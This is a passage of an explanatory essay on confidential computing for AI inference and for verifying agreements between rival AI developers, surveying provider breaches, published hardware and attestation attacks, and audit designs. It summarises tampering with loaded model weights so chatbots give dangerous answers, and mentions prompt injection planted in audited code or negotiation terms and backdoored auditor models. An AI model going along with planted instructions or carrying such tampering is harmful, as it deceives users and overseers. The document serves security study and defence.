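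| Tinfoil | In use | The design, including how it measures settings |
| NEAR AI and Phala | In use | Source code and attestation reports |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Design | A white paper |
| OpenAI's private inference | In testing in November 2026 | A white paper |

Being able to inspect a system helps little unless competent people inspect it. Miller found that the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice had received only one professional audit, which covered a shared component in 2025. Miller knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covered this software. Volunteers do most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews since March 2026, including one by Miller, had examined the Venice code that contained the flaw without finding it.

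These services protect one user from the operator, which is easier than protecting rivals from each other. A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary of some messages both supplies the input and receives the answer, so nothing in the input has to be kept out of the answer. Alice and Bob would need additional software to check inputs, restrict the answer and count runs. All of this software would have to be part of the measured code, since a host working for Bob could otherwise switch it off.

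The operator of a large public service shouldn't be able to single out one user and send that user's requests to a compromised machine. To prevent this, designers use relays to hide who is making each request, and they publish every software release in a public log so that a special version for one user would stand out. Relays don't help Alice and Bob if the host already knows it is serving them, so they would have to rely on the log and check every attestation report themselves.

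An outside auditor can do the checks in place of the users, by requesting a report from the machine and reviewing the code without seeing anyone's data. Alice and Bob could split the cost of a thorough review that neither might be willing to pay for alone, and each could still run the final check of the machine's report.

### The planted-secret test

Most AI providers ask customers to rely on a promise instead of attestation. A common promise is zero data retention, meaning the provider won't store prompts or replies after processing them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported a large test of such promises by the security company Dragos.

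The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how Dragos planted web links and login credentials, including keys to an empty cloud account, in about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person or program had read.

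Intruders had broken into three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest break-in, an intruder stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included some requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the intruder was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers had the zero-retention setting.

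Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that one marketplace sends each request to the lowest-priced seller, and that sellers who turn on logging can keep the prompts. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. In another case, someone posted a planted link in an office chat 24 days after Dragos sent it in a prompt.

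One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If Alice and Bob's host did this, it would be running a different prompt from the one they had agreed on, so the problem would go beyond privacy.

OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) also announced that 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models, had lost their zero-retention status, some only as a precaution.

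The results are strong evidence against relying on a privacy setting, but their implications for TEEs are less clear. Miller reports that Phala, which runs only TEE-based services, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. TEE providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one of the three removals is disproportionate to their share. But three cases are too few to show that TEE providers are more vulnerable than others.

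Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. The open-source developer Steve Phillips had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in such a mode. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well the protection works, because Phala wasn't using it. Customers who never check an attestation report can't tell whether the provider has switched the protection on.

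A separate break-in at NEAR AI is more troubling because it exposed data inside a working enclave. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served its models, and gained control of one server. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents, all from systems outside the protected environment.

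NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing can't protect against a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Miller adds that the company had left SGLang's administrative controls without a password, and that a bug in NEAR AI's own software let outside requests reach them. One of those controls updates the model's weights, an operation that a stateless environment shouldn't include.

The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing NEAR AI's published software since July. It noted the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only one other program stood between those controls and outside requests. It missed the two flaws that let someone use this weakness to break in. Confidential requests were exposed even though outsiders could see exactly which software NEAR AI was running and a reviewer had identified the weak point. A smaller program written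 only for Alice and Bob's task would have fewer places where reviewers could miss a flaw.

Another limitation of planted secrets is that they expose only a thief who tries the credentials or opens the links, and somebody who wants Alice's business plan has no reason to do either. A provider that triggered no alarms may still have leaked prompts. Dragos recommends that developers plant such credentials in their own prompts. Alice and Bob could do this in trial runs with invented plans, which might reveal an ordinary thief but probably wouldn't reveal a host that was copying plans for Bob.

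## Published breaks of attested hardware

At Phala, the breached server was bypassing the hardware's protection, and at NEAR AI, the intruder exploited software inside the enclave. Academic researchers have broken the protection itself in laboratory tests on Intel and AMD processors. Most of their attacks target Intel SGX, which protects a single program, or Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine.

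How much a break matters to Alice and Bob depends on which guarantee fails. If secrecy fails, the host can read both business plans. Restricting the answer to "first" or "second" doesn't help, because the host reads the inputs directly. Repairing the hardware later can't make the plans secret again.

If integrity fails, the host can change the model, the prompt or the verdict while the program runs. Alice might then receive a false "second" from a genuine machine. This failure is easier to correct, because an arbiter can run the agreed model again and compare the verdicts if both parties kept their files and inference is deterministic.

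If attestation fails, an attacker can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. This is the worst of the failures, because Alice would send her plan to a program that might copy it and return any verdict the attacker chose. She would have no warning, since she uses the report to detect a swapped model.

In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted attestation keys from SGX processors using only software on the same machine. Plundervolt, published in 2019, let someone who controlled the host's software corrupt calculations inside an SGX enclave. Intel released updates in response to both, but updates help Alice only if attestation exposes the machines that lack them. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still had trusted status in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

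### Physical access to the server

Someone who taps the connection between a protected processor and its memory modules sees only encrypted data. In a dissertation on confidential computing, Wilke criticizes the encryption that manufacturers chose. It is deterministic, so the same value in the same place always encrypts the same way, and an observer can recognise repeats. It also does not fully protect against tampering with the memory's contents.

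BadRAM, an early attack on this weakness, needed less than $10 of equipment to fake attestation reports for SEV-SNP and put back doors into protected machines, according to its discoverers, quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, affected SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. Battering RAM also affected SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News (2025), WireTap extracted a key that can sign reports for any SGX program. The aggregator Particle News puts the cost of the equipment at $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for WireTap, which took about 45 minutes to obtain the key.

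On October 22, 2025, the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) wrote that these weaknesses did not directly apply to TDX or to the newer DDR5 memory. It noted that the researchers couldn't test TDX because their boards worked only with DDR4. Six days later, Intel and AMD published notices about TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines. It can also extract attestation keys, which an attacker could use to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing for graphics processors, according to the same report. The Intel machine in the tests had all its security updates, so checking the firmware version would not have helped Alice.

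In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack on current servers that uses an interposer to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it. The parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The attacker must already control the host's software and needs one brief visit to install the interposer.

| Attack | Products affected | Guarantee lost | Equipment | Manufacturers' response |
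|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity | $50 | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | Secrecy and attestation | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secrecy and attestation | Second-hand laboratory equipment | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | TDX, Scalable SGX (the server version) and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Integrity; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | $159 | Researchers told Intel and AMD in advance |

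### Memory that is encrypted but out of date

DDRop works because encryption hides data but doesn't show whether it is current. Suppose the environment updates its count of completed runs from 4 to 5. If the new value never reaches the memory, the old one stays there, correctly encrypted. The processor later reads 4 and detects no error, because 4 was valid when the processor wrote it.

Freshness is the guarantee that memory always returns the latest value written to it. To provide it, a processor needs a trustworthy record of the current version of everything in memory and must check that record on every read. Intel's original SGX processors did this for a protected area of about 128 megabytes, but a server with a terabyte of memory has roughly 8,000 times as much to check. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that today's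 designs omit freshness to cover the large memories of cloud servers.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used stale data on TDX to gain control over memory that should have been inaccessible to them. They read a victim machine's private memory and then restored the original contents, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also got a machine running software they chose to pass attestation as a trusted machine.

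TDX has a default mode, which Intel (2026) calls logical integrity, and an optional stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. The researchers demonstrated the theft of a victim's data only in the default mode, but the forged attestation works in both. Alice can therefore reduce the danger to an honest machine by insisting on the stronger mode, but an attacker could still direct her to a dishonest machine that appears to meet all her conditions.

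The attack is also harder to notice than earlier ones. Previous DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, so an alert operator might have detected them. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

### One stolen key

Most of these attacks require access to a particular server, but an attacker can avoid much of that requirement by stealing an attestation key. They can take the key from a server they buy and then sign reports from anywhere, so keeping Alice's plan in a guarded building gives much less protection.

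Each SGX processor has its own key, so stealing one key compromises only that processor's identity. But as Keysight points out, Alice can't recognize a report signed with a stolen key, so one compromised processor anywhere in the world is enough to deceive her if she accepts any genuine Intel processor. This is true however well her intended host guards its own machines.

She could instead accept reports only from particular processors. Before the run, she and Bob would record the identity of each processor in the machine and agree on who has had custody of it. An attacker would then need the key from one of those processors. This suits two companies that plan to use the same machine for years, but not a customer of a large cloud service, which may send each request to a different server.

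Checking the graphics processor separately doesn't solve the problem either, because Alice needs the main processor's report to know that the protected virtual machine is using the graphics processor properly. If an attacker can forge that report, a genuine signature from an Nvidia chip doesn't show that her plan stays inside the protected system.

### Whether physical attacks count

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work does not change Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on an attack that could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of protected machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes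 physical attacks, along with side channels and flaws in the software that runs the model.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. They list access to the racks by technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities. In each case, the attacker needs only a short time with the machine.

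The manufacturers had disclosed in their published threat models that their products don't protect against physical attacks. This exclusion is defensible, because protecting a large memory against someone holding the hardware is expensive, and many customers mainly want protection from remote intruders or from administrators working at a screen. But a product with this exclusion can't support the stronger claim that customers need not trust the company housing the server.

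Manufacturers also sometimes mitigate attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access and lies outside the threat model, but AMD issued mitigations in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. Alice should therefore check the response to each attack rather than assume that every physical weakness will remain.

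These attacks require physical access, so Alice and Bob's security depends on who can touch the machine. If it is in Bob's office, he has all the access he needs, and the fact that Intel's documents exclude such attacks does not protect Alice. They could keep the machine in a locked room that neither can enter alone, inspect it together before each run, and seal the case. If it is in a distant data center, they would have to trust the operator's guards and staff, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

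The low prices also change the economics of bribery. Stephenson and colleagues' estimate of when TEE providers would collude left out attacks on the hardware itself. The price of a $159 board is negligible compared with a secret worth millions. The larger obstacles for an attacker are getting the expertise, finding a person with access, and the chance of being caught. DDRop reduces the expertise needed because the researchers have released their designs and code.

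### Control of the host's software

An attacker who controls the host may not need to open the server, because the host includes the hypervisor and the BIOS. The hypervisor is the software that controls when virtual machines start and what resources they get, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts the server. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to keep data secret from both, so the manufacturers can't dismiss attacks through them as out of scope.

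The Mior attack, from ETH Zurich, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card. With these, the researchers could read and change the memory of a machine protected by SEV-SNP, and make a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only because it doesn't require tampering with the processor or the memory modules.

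The part of the attack that exposed memory worked in all 1,000 attempts on a processor from AMD's Zen 5 generation. The team tested no other processors, so the result doesn't show that every AMD server is vulnerable. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, became public in the same week. It requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS, and it breaks only secrecy. According to *SKYFALL*, privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines and other supposedly isolated parts of an AMD processor. In one test, the team recovered a disk-encryption key. For Alice, leaking a short key can be as bad as leaking the whole plan, because the host may already have an encrypted copy of the plan.

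| Attack | Product affected | Access required | Guarantee lost | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 5 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Secrecy | Processor update dated August 12, 2026; platform update planned for November |
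| TDXRay | TDX | Control of the host | Secrecy | Intel recommends changes to the protected software |

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes a more limited leak, in which the host can't read the contents of a program's memory but may be able to infer secrets from the way the program uses it. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines, so that patterns of memory use don't depend on secret data. Duddu and He applied the same principle when they made TME read every database record in the same order. But this protection has to come from the software rather than the chip, so Alice's auditor would have to check that the whole program follows the rule.

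Attacks have broken AMD's protection repeatedly in a short time. *RMPocalypse* (2025) reported an attack that defeats every confidential-computing guarantee on all processors that support SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. Three more attacks, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, belong to the same family as Mior. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw, apparently the one behind Fabricked, that lets an attacker with administrative privileges threaten the integrity of protected machines on some Zen 5 processors. AMD has released or scheduled fixes. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another flaw, apparently the one behind Staleus, that lets a malicious hypervisor undermine integrity.

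*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces this family of attacks to a conflict in the design of SEV-SNP, which treats the hypervisor and BIOS as hostile but still lets both configure the connections between parts of the processor. The security hardware relies on those connections to deliver its data correctly. Their configuration is spread over dozens of components and is too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at full scale. Fixing one flaw therefore gives little assurance that no similar flaw remains. Mior, for example, is separate from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not affect it.

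SecurityWeek reports that a team at the German research center CISPA used another attack, StackWarp, to reconstruct a private key and run its own code with high privileges inside a machine protected by SEV-SNP. The attack typically requires privileged control of the host. SecurityWeek considers its use in practice unlikely, but names rogue employees and sophisticated intruders as possible attackers. Alice would face a rogue employee if Bob's rivals paid someone at the hosting company.

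Manufacturers can often fix the flaws behind software attacks without replacing the hardware, and Alice can then refuse machines with old firmware. But the fixes can take considerable time to reach customers. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated August, but the company scheduled the platform update for December, after the attack became public, and server makers then have to pass it on to customers. Until they do, Alice might have no fully updated AMD machine to rent. It is usually better for her to wait a few weeks than to send a secret she can't take back.

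### A connection that ends at the wrong machine

Even a sound enclave protects Alice only if her data reaches it. Attested TLS combines the encryption used for web traffic with an attestation report, so a customer can check the software on a server and open an encrypted connection to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden that found this check can fail to protect the connection.

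In the resulting diversion attacks, the client verifies a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The attacker needs a compromised machine and the ability to redirect the connection to it. Sardar's group tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The published weakness was rated high severity and affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

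The attack breaks the connection between an accurate report and the machine that receives the data. If it works against Alice, another machine reads her plan, even if the legitimate server is working correctly and fully updated. Comparing keys with Bob would help if only one of them had been diverted, but their keys would match if both had reached the same wrong machine.

SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where the server is. This weakens the manufacturers' argument that customers can leave physical security to the data center. A locked building protects Alice only if she knows her plan went there, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show the server's location.

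A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. SC Media reported in July that neither product had a completed fix. Before using either product, Alice should ask the supplier how it has dealt with the flaw (CVE-2026-33697) and whether anyone has verified that the new version prevents diversion. A new way of attaching the report to the connection would not by itself be enough evidence that it does, because many such methods have failed.

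### Changing a model after it has loaded

In October 2026, CNN reported that attackers could tamper with AI hardware and make chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*, 2026). The story was based on work by the security company Eclypsium. Nvidia took part in the demonstrations, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

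The Chinese-language article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium remotely changed a model's weights, which raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also describes an altered model that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack can take less than a minute and that users may not notice it.

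Both demonstrations concern integrity. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on the "integrity gap" between the verified files and the model producing answers. An attacker with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after the files are verified. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

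The demonstrations are not evidence that anyone broke confidential computing. 何's account doesn't mention it, and a properly configured TEE should keep the host's operating system away from the model. Nvidia told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. The research is better evidence against running Alice and Bob's comparison on an ordinary server, where the host could change a verdict without touching the published model file.

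An attacker who wants Bob to win might need to change the model only slightly. A small bias toward "first", which names Alice's plan as the riskier one, could reverse a close case, and Alice would see only a permitted word. Her tests of the original model would no longer apply to the model that judged her plan. A cryptographic proof such as FlashProve's could expose the change even if the attacker had defeated the hardware, but not yet for inputs as long as a business plan.

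### Enclaves that keep integrity without secrecy

Secrets have often leaked from enclaves. In *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined what an enclave could still do if its host could watch the whole computation but not change it. The signing key of this "transparent enclave" stays secret, so other people can still verify what program ran and what it returned.

This would be useless for a machine that receives both Alice's and Bob's plans, since the host would read them. It works when the machine's owner also owns the secret. In the audit that Shumailov and colleagues proposed, a company could run an agreed public model on its code, using its own server, and send the regulator only the signed YES or NO. The company would see only its own code and a model that anyone can download. The regulator would still need evidence that the company actually uses this code.

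Alice and Bob could use the same arrangement if the model could answer their question by scoring each plan separately. Each would run the agreed model on their own premises, where their plan would stay, and obtain a signed score from 1 to 100. A small MPC protocol could then check the signatures and compare the scores without revealing either party's score to the other. Checking signatures inside MPC would take more computation than comparing two numbers, but far less than running a language model there. Each enclave could also sign a fingerprint of the plan along with the score, in case an arbiter had to check the file later.

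But each party would have unlimited physical access to its own machine and a strong reason to cheat. Bob could spend weeks trying to extract his processor's signing key or forge its measurement, so attacks that break attestation would matter more than they do on a neutral host's server. Bob could also test inputs on the model in advance, because a transparent enclave hides nothing from its owner, not even the weights.

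If Bob forged a score, Alice would receive a false verdict, but he would learn no more about her plan than the comparison revealed. On a shared machine, he could use the same break to read the whole plan. A transparent enclave can't help when a model must read two manuscripts side by side to decide whether they contain the same idea. For that task, Alice and Bob still need hardware that keeps secrets from whoever holds it.

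## Checking compliance between AI developers

Suppose Alice and Bob now run rival AI companies and have agreed to keep their models below some limit. Alice will comply only if she can tell that Bob is complying too. The evidence is in Bob's weights, training data and research plans, which he won't show to anyone, least of all Alice, and she is just as unwilling to show hers.

*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes this problem from the verification computer scientists are used to, in which a developer checks a system it fully controls. When Alice checks Bob's compliance, she has no control over his system and sees only the signals of compliance that he sends her.

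On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the basis for the limits. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

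If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower one. Once the companies agree on the text and on how to count tokens, perplexity is a fixed calculation, but whether safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment. Neither check would show whether Bob has a stronger model that he never submitted.

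### A mediator for the negotiations

Alice and Bob have to agree on a rule before they can check compliance with it, and each may be afraid to propose terms first. If Alice says she would accept a six-month pause, Bob learns how far she is willing to go, even if the talks fail. In one published sketch, each company would tell a language model in an enclave what terms it would accept, and the model would report only whether a deal is possible. This resembles an NDAI agreement, but without the bargaining or the payment.

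If the terms were only numbers, such as the longest acceptable pause, the companies could use MPC to compare them without a model. A model becomes useful when the terms contain exceptions. For example, Alice might accept a pause on training but not on safety research, while Bob counts much more work as safety research than she does. But the terms are then free text, so either company could plant an instruction to the model in its terms, and "a deal exists" no longer has an exact definition.

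A failed negotiation also reveals to Alice that Bob won't accept her terms. If she is allowed to resubmit slightly softer ones, she can find his limit. Nothing forces either company to submit its true terms. If the model finds a deal, somebody still has to check that both companies keep it. The sketch is untested, so only argument supports using a model as mediator.

### An auditor that reads code and logs

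Shumailov and colleagues proposed an audit in which a model reads a company's code and database and answers only yes or no. An auditor model could read Bob's training code and training logs in the same way. This is attractive for a rule that requires adequate safeguards, because no simple program can decide what is adequate.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a similar possibility, in which rival countries trust one AI system to evaluate their models. They think the system could verify complex properties without revealing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favorably. Models have since become much better at reading code, but that doesn't solve two other problems.

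The company under audit writes everything the auditing model reads, so it could plant instructions to the model in its code or logs. No published defence against prompt injection stops every such attack.

The other problem is that the most capable auditors are models built by the companies under audit. If Alice's company trained the model that reads Bob's code, Bob has to worry that the model contains a back door or favors Alice. An open model from neither company would be more neutral, but Bob could practice fooling it in private before the audit.

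Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software has an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they have seen. Programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, and both sides can inspect every byte of it. This is a good argument for an ordinary program, but it applies only partly to a language model. The software around the model can prevent it from remembering anything, but nobody can read billions of weights and confirm that the verdict will be fair.

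### A fixed test with no judge

The companies can avoid relying on a model's judgment if the model is only the thing being tested. Protected hardware runs an agreed test on the model and signs the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and built such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave. The enclave compresses the model to a smaller version and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two.
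2. The audit. The developer loads the encrypted model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and releases one overall result. It signs this result together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
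3. Use. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the loaded model is the audited one and signs each reply. If a reply is harmful, the customer can show a regulator the signed record as evidence of what the audit missed.

With the last step, a developer can't pass the audit with one model and sell another, at least to customers who check the signatures.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a protected virtual machine. The enclaves had no graphics processor, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit the available memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and repeated the tests without an enclave and on a graphics processor.

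| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only a tenth, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. The rest of the overhead came from using ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure matches their prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At those prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. For a single audit, time is a bigger obstacle than money, because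 100,000 tokens cost less than six dollars but take 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The compressed model's lower scores matter more for compliance. On MMLU, it scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit version, partly because the scoring software couldn't read some of its answers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and offer the compressed model's score as a valid approximation. The signed statement proves that one model came from the other, but not that they are equally capable. Checking a limit on capability would require the full model's score, since compression tends to make a model look weaker.

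Even a fixed test can contain some judgment. One of the three benchmarks, ToxicChat, uses a classifier, a program trained to label text as toxic or harmless. But the classifier is the same for every developer, and the auditor can measure its error rate in advance.

The parties also have to trust Amazon, which makes the protected hardware and hosts it. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make the result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal, as with Alice and Bob's business plans. The enclave doesn't stop customers from learning about the model by prompting it.

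### The double-blind pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial between Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, using a protected H100 GPU. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology data set stood in for the institute's questions, so the trial involved no real secrets. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. The machines needed 71 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving the code.

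By August 2026, both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's proprietary models without showing Google their prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. In one test, AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from MLCommons, which maintains industry benchmarks. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

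According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies, so they received free text instead of a single score. Google gave up little by allowing this, because anyone who can use a model receives its replies anyway.

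The evaluators had good reason to keep their prompts secret. As Harack explains, a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. The questions may also be dangerous, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons, for example, may contain some of that knowledge.

Secret code is harder to accommodate than secret data. If Google hides part of the program that runs its model, the evaluators can't tell whether that part copies their prompts. *Double Blind Evals* addresses this by letting hidden code call only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as the arithmetic operations of an open-source library. The evaluators then know that the hidden part can't leak their prompts, even though they don't know what it does. The pilot didn't fully achieve this because Gemini's program used proprietary components that the team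 judged too difficult to replace, so AVERI accepted a setup that it couldn't completely inspect.

In the pilot, Google owned the model, hosted the machine, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was the company being tested. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 also suggest that a determined host may not need the manufacturer's help. None of this is evidence that Google looked at the prompts, and it had little reason to attack its own pilot. But the pilot is much better evidence that two organizations can agree to such a test than that the test would withstand a company determined to cheat.

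*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores. Its overhead figure of less than 5 percent comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the pilot. The pilot's model fit on one graphics processor, but the largest models need protected clusters, which the team plans to try next. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

Even so, the evidence for using a fixed test is clearly stronger than the evidence for using a language model as a mediator or an auditor. Two groups have built systems that run a confidential test on a confidential model. The result establishes only that a particular model got a particular score, so nobody has to trust a language model's reading of a rival's documents. A fixed test would suit a rule based on perplexity, but if the rule required adequate safeguards, someone would still have to decide what a score means.

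### Compute that nobody declared

A mediator, an auditor and a fixed test all check only what Bob gives them. If he submits one model and trains another, every signature can be valid and every answer correct even though he is breaking the agreement.

Gloria Z divides the task into three parts. Suppose Bob declares the jobs his chips have run. Alice needs to know whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared jobs follow the rule, and whether the list is complete. Enclaves can help with accuracy and compliance, but they don't show that the list is complete, because an attestation report covers one virtual machine and contains nothing about what else is running on the same chips.

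Gloria Z gives an example of how much this matters. A data center has 10,000 graphics processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the checks account for 99 percent of their work. The missing 1 percent performs

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets its strict threshold for training at 10²⁴ operations. The missing 1 percent would reach it in 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, if the chips ran at full speed all the time. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

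To be sure that this data center couldn't reach the threshold within a year, Alice would have to account for all but 0.3 percent of its capacity. In a data center ten times larger, she would have to account for all but 0.03 percent.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem of undeclared compute in two. Inspectors must account for everything that known data centers do and make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Software inside an enclave might help with known data centers, but it can't find unreported ones. To find those, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor.

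The rule determines how small a violation the inspectors must be able to find. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. The missing 1 percent in the example is 100 chips, so a system could meet their standard and still fail to enforce the treaty's threshold.

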